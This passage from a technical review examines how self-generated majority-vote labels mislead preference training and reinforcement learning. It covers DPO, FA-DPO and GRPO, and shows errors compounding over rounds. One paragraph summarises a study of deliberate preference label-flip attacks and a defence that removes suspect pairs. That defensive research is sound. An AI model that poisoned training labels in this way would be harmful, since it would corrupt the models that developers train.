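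Measuring Qwen's confidence at the answer itself didn't solve the problem. On 69 questions set aside for this test, when a sample disagreed with the majority, the odds Qwen gave its answer over the next option were typically at least 780 million to one. Across the whole benchmark, right answers were slightly more likely than wrong ones to have high confidence. But there was no detectable difference among responses to the same question, which are the responses a preference pair has to compare.

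Both models are small, and Bahuguna couldn't afford to complete the planned tests of reasoning models. But the paper cites related results from Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found stable errors in two stronger models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on financial questions. These models were right about nine times in ten, yet 60% of their errors were answers that stayed at least 80% consistent when the question was reworded.

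### When overriding the majority helps

A second attempt at the problem might identify a wrong majority when agreement can't. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested this on 150 competition mathematics questions with three open reasoning models (R1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B). They took a majority vote over 16 responses, then collected eight more answers and replaced the majority answer only if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. They tried thresholds of five, six, seven and eight.

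The original vote was right on 78.4% of questions, and the right answer appeared among the 16 responses on 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared only 43% of the time. A wrong vote could therefore reverse a pair on at most 9.3% of questions. On another 12.3%, every response was wrong, so any pair would be a tie (derived).

The source of the eight extra answers made a large difference:

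- **More reasoning by the same model** changed only 1.0% of votes when five had to agree, and none when seven had to. On questions with a wrong majority, at least five of the new responses repeated the wrong answer 31% of the time.
- **Programs written by the same model and then executed** corrected 2.8 votes per 100 and spoiled 0.7 when five had to agree. With six, they corrected 2.6 and spoiled none.
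- **A more accurate model** corrected 9.0 votes per 100 when five had to agree, but combining two models never clearly beat using the more accurate one alone.

In a separate test, gpt-oss-20b predicted the outputs of its programs instead of running them. Running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions never changed a vote. This suggests running the programs added information the model lacked, although the changes came from only five questions. Even in the main test, programs corrected only about one in eight wrong votes when six had to agree (derived).

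### A flip probability for each pair

Xu and colleagues, who give each pair its own flip probability, presented their method as Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO) at the AAAI conference in 2026. With εᵢ for the flip probability of pair i, the probability of its recorded mark is

(1 − εᵢ)σ(mᵢ) + εᵢσ(−mᵢ),

and the loss is its negative logarithm. A logistic regression estimates the flip probability:

εᵢ = σ(ω · hᵢ + ω₀).

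The features hᵢ are the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the model, and of their implicit rewards. None of them depends on which response is marked as chosen.

When the flip probability εᵢ exceeds one half, the update reverses. At a margin of zero, a pair with εᵢ = 0.07 has a weight of 0.43, while one with εᵢ = 0.77 has a weight of −0.27 (derived). With accurate flip probabilities, FA-DPO would therefore learn the correct order on both kinds of question in the mixed example.

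Xu and colleagues prove that the same model minimises FA-DPO's loss on noisy data and DPO's loss on clean data. The proof requires the true flip probability of every pair, and none of these probabilities can be exactly one half. A second theorem shows that training quickly finds the right parameters ω for the flip model, but only if the language model's preference probabilities are already correct and the features vary enough. Each result therefore relies on the other's conclusion. In practice, FA-DPO fits the flip model during a warm-up stage and then alternates between updating it and the language model.

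The formula is also ambiguous, because changing mᵢ to −mᵢ and εᵢ to 1 − εᵢ gives the same probability. A correct preference with 23% flips therefore fits the data exactly as well as the opposite preference with 77% flips (derived), and the choice between them depends on the starting model. If that model's own votes produced the labels, it already leans towards them, and FA-DPO would probably estimate a low flip rate on the harder questions.

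The experiments didn't test this case. Xu and colleagues used a logistic model with similar features to choose which labels to flip. The table shows how accurately Pythia-1B ranked clean test pairs after training on UltraFeedback.

| Training | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
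| ROPO | 70.8% | 58.9% | 54.1% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

With 40% of labels flipped by a rule, none of the earlier corrections did much better than guessing, and rDPO did slightly worse than guessing. FA-DPO kept most of its accuracy, but the flips followed the kind of pattern it was designed to detect. Without added flips, its win rate was 66.9%, almost the same as DPO's 67.0%.

Another approach is to limit the damage without modelling the errors. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, assume that an attacker may reverse any K of N pairs. They study log-linear models, in which training changes only the weights on fixed features. Reversing a pair then shifts its gradient by a constant amount of size s, which is β times the distance between the two responses' features. Because s doesn't depend on which response is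 marked as preferred, their method can remove the K pairs with the largest s before training. If δ is the largest s that remains, the surviving reversals shift the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K), whichever pairs they affect. Removing clean pairs adds a separate error. The guarantee requires an upper limit on the number of reversals and doesn't cover the training of a full language model. The method also suits deliberate attacks better than mistaken votes, because two responses from one model may have similar features, in which case a wrongly marked pair may not be removed.

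### Why some wrong votes cancel out

The mixed example treats each question separately, which may be too pessimistic because all questions share the model's parameters. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt. For five models, they compared the update from rewarding the majority answer with the update from rewarding the true answer. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error.

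One proposed explanation for why training can tolerate wrong votes is that they push the parameters in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while correct votes share a direction. In one batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 questions. The update based on votes still raised the expected share of right answers on 82% of those questions, because the other questions in the batch outweighed each question's own wrong label.

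Errors that follow a shared rule don't cancel in this way. Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine between the expected update and the update from true answers, where 1 means the same direction. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1, but flipping 20% according to response length lowered it to 0.29. With 31% flipped by length, it fell to −0.13. A judge that favours long answers may therefore do more harm than a vote with the same error rate.

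Majority voting gave the wrong reward to only 7.5% of responses from the model in this comparison, so the result may not extend to a dataset with 41% reversed pairs. True answers also produced a better model. After 20 training steps with Qwen3-4B-Base, the accuracy of a 64-sample majority on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with rewards from majority votes and to 84.5% with rewards from true answers.

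### Errors over repeated rounds

When training repeats, one round's errors affect the next round's marks. The table shows how this happens in the mixed example, assuming that each round reaches DPO's optimum on every question separately, with β = 1, and that the updated model then votes again and becomes the new reference. All figures in the table are derived.

| | Right on easier questions | Right on harder questions | Average | Questions giving a pair | Pairs reversed |
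|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 40% | 55% | 78% | 41% |
| After one round | 97% | 17% | 57% | 49% | 76% |
| After two rounds | 100% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.5% | nearly 100% |

The first round improves average accuracy, which could make the method look successful. But the model now gives the same answer every time on most of the easier questions, so they produce no pairs. The remaining pairs come mostly from the harder questions, and the noise rate rises to 76%. After the second round, the model is almost always wrong on the harder questions, so it produces few right answers that could correct it.

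Real training should be less extreme because it shares parameters between questions. Still, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern of early improvement and later collapse in work by Shafayat and colleagues (2025). Wang and colleagues found that models collapsed on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest when their starting accuracy was very low. Qwen2.5-1.5B, initially right on 0.8% of samples, and Llama-3.2-3B, right on 0.3%, collapsed under all four label-free methods tested. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 6.1% to 13.3% with Wang and colleagues' own method, which updates more cautiously when the vote is close. The method targets only chance errors in the vote.

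Training a model on its own majority answers can also make its wrong answers more stable. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, using 250 questions about charts. On scatter plots, where the original majority was often wrong, the model's wrong answers became more stable, though the size of the effect varied. On chart types absent from training, its answers became more consistent but less accurate.

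Wilson and colleagues measured how errors accumulate over nine training steps. The errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the updates from true answers. This small overlap made the errors grow slightly faster than random steps would. The run was too short to show whether the errors would eventually dominate.

### Signals from outside the loop

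Being more selective about votes doesn't add the missing information. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding a majority answer only when the vote is concentrated and well separated from the alternatives. This avoids rewarding many weak majorities, but Qwen's results on GPQA show that a concentrated vote can also be wrong.

When a program can check an answer, running code provides some independent evidence of whether the answer is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses verification to weight the votes before they become training labels. The model can still misread the problem and write a program for the wrong question, and many open-ended tasks can't be checked by running code.

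True answers are a more general remedy, if they are available. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that adding correct labels to some questions where the vote was wrong substantially reduced collapse. The most effective strategy used the true answers to choose which questions to label, so it shows how much labels could help but not how to find the right questions without those answers. Choosing at random may be enough in some cases. In the mixed example, 41% of pairs are reversed at the start and 76% after one round, so random checks would find many errors (derived).
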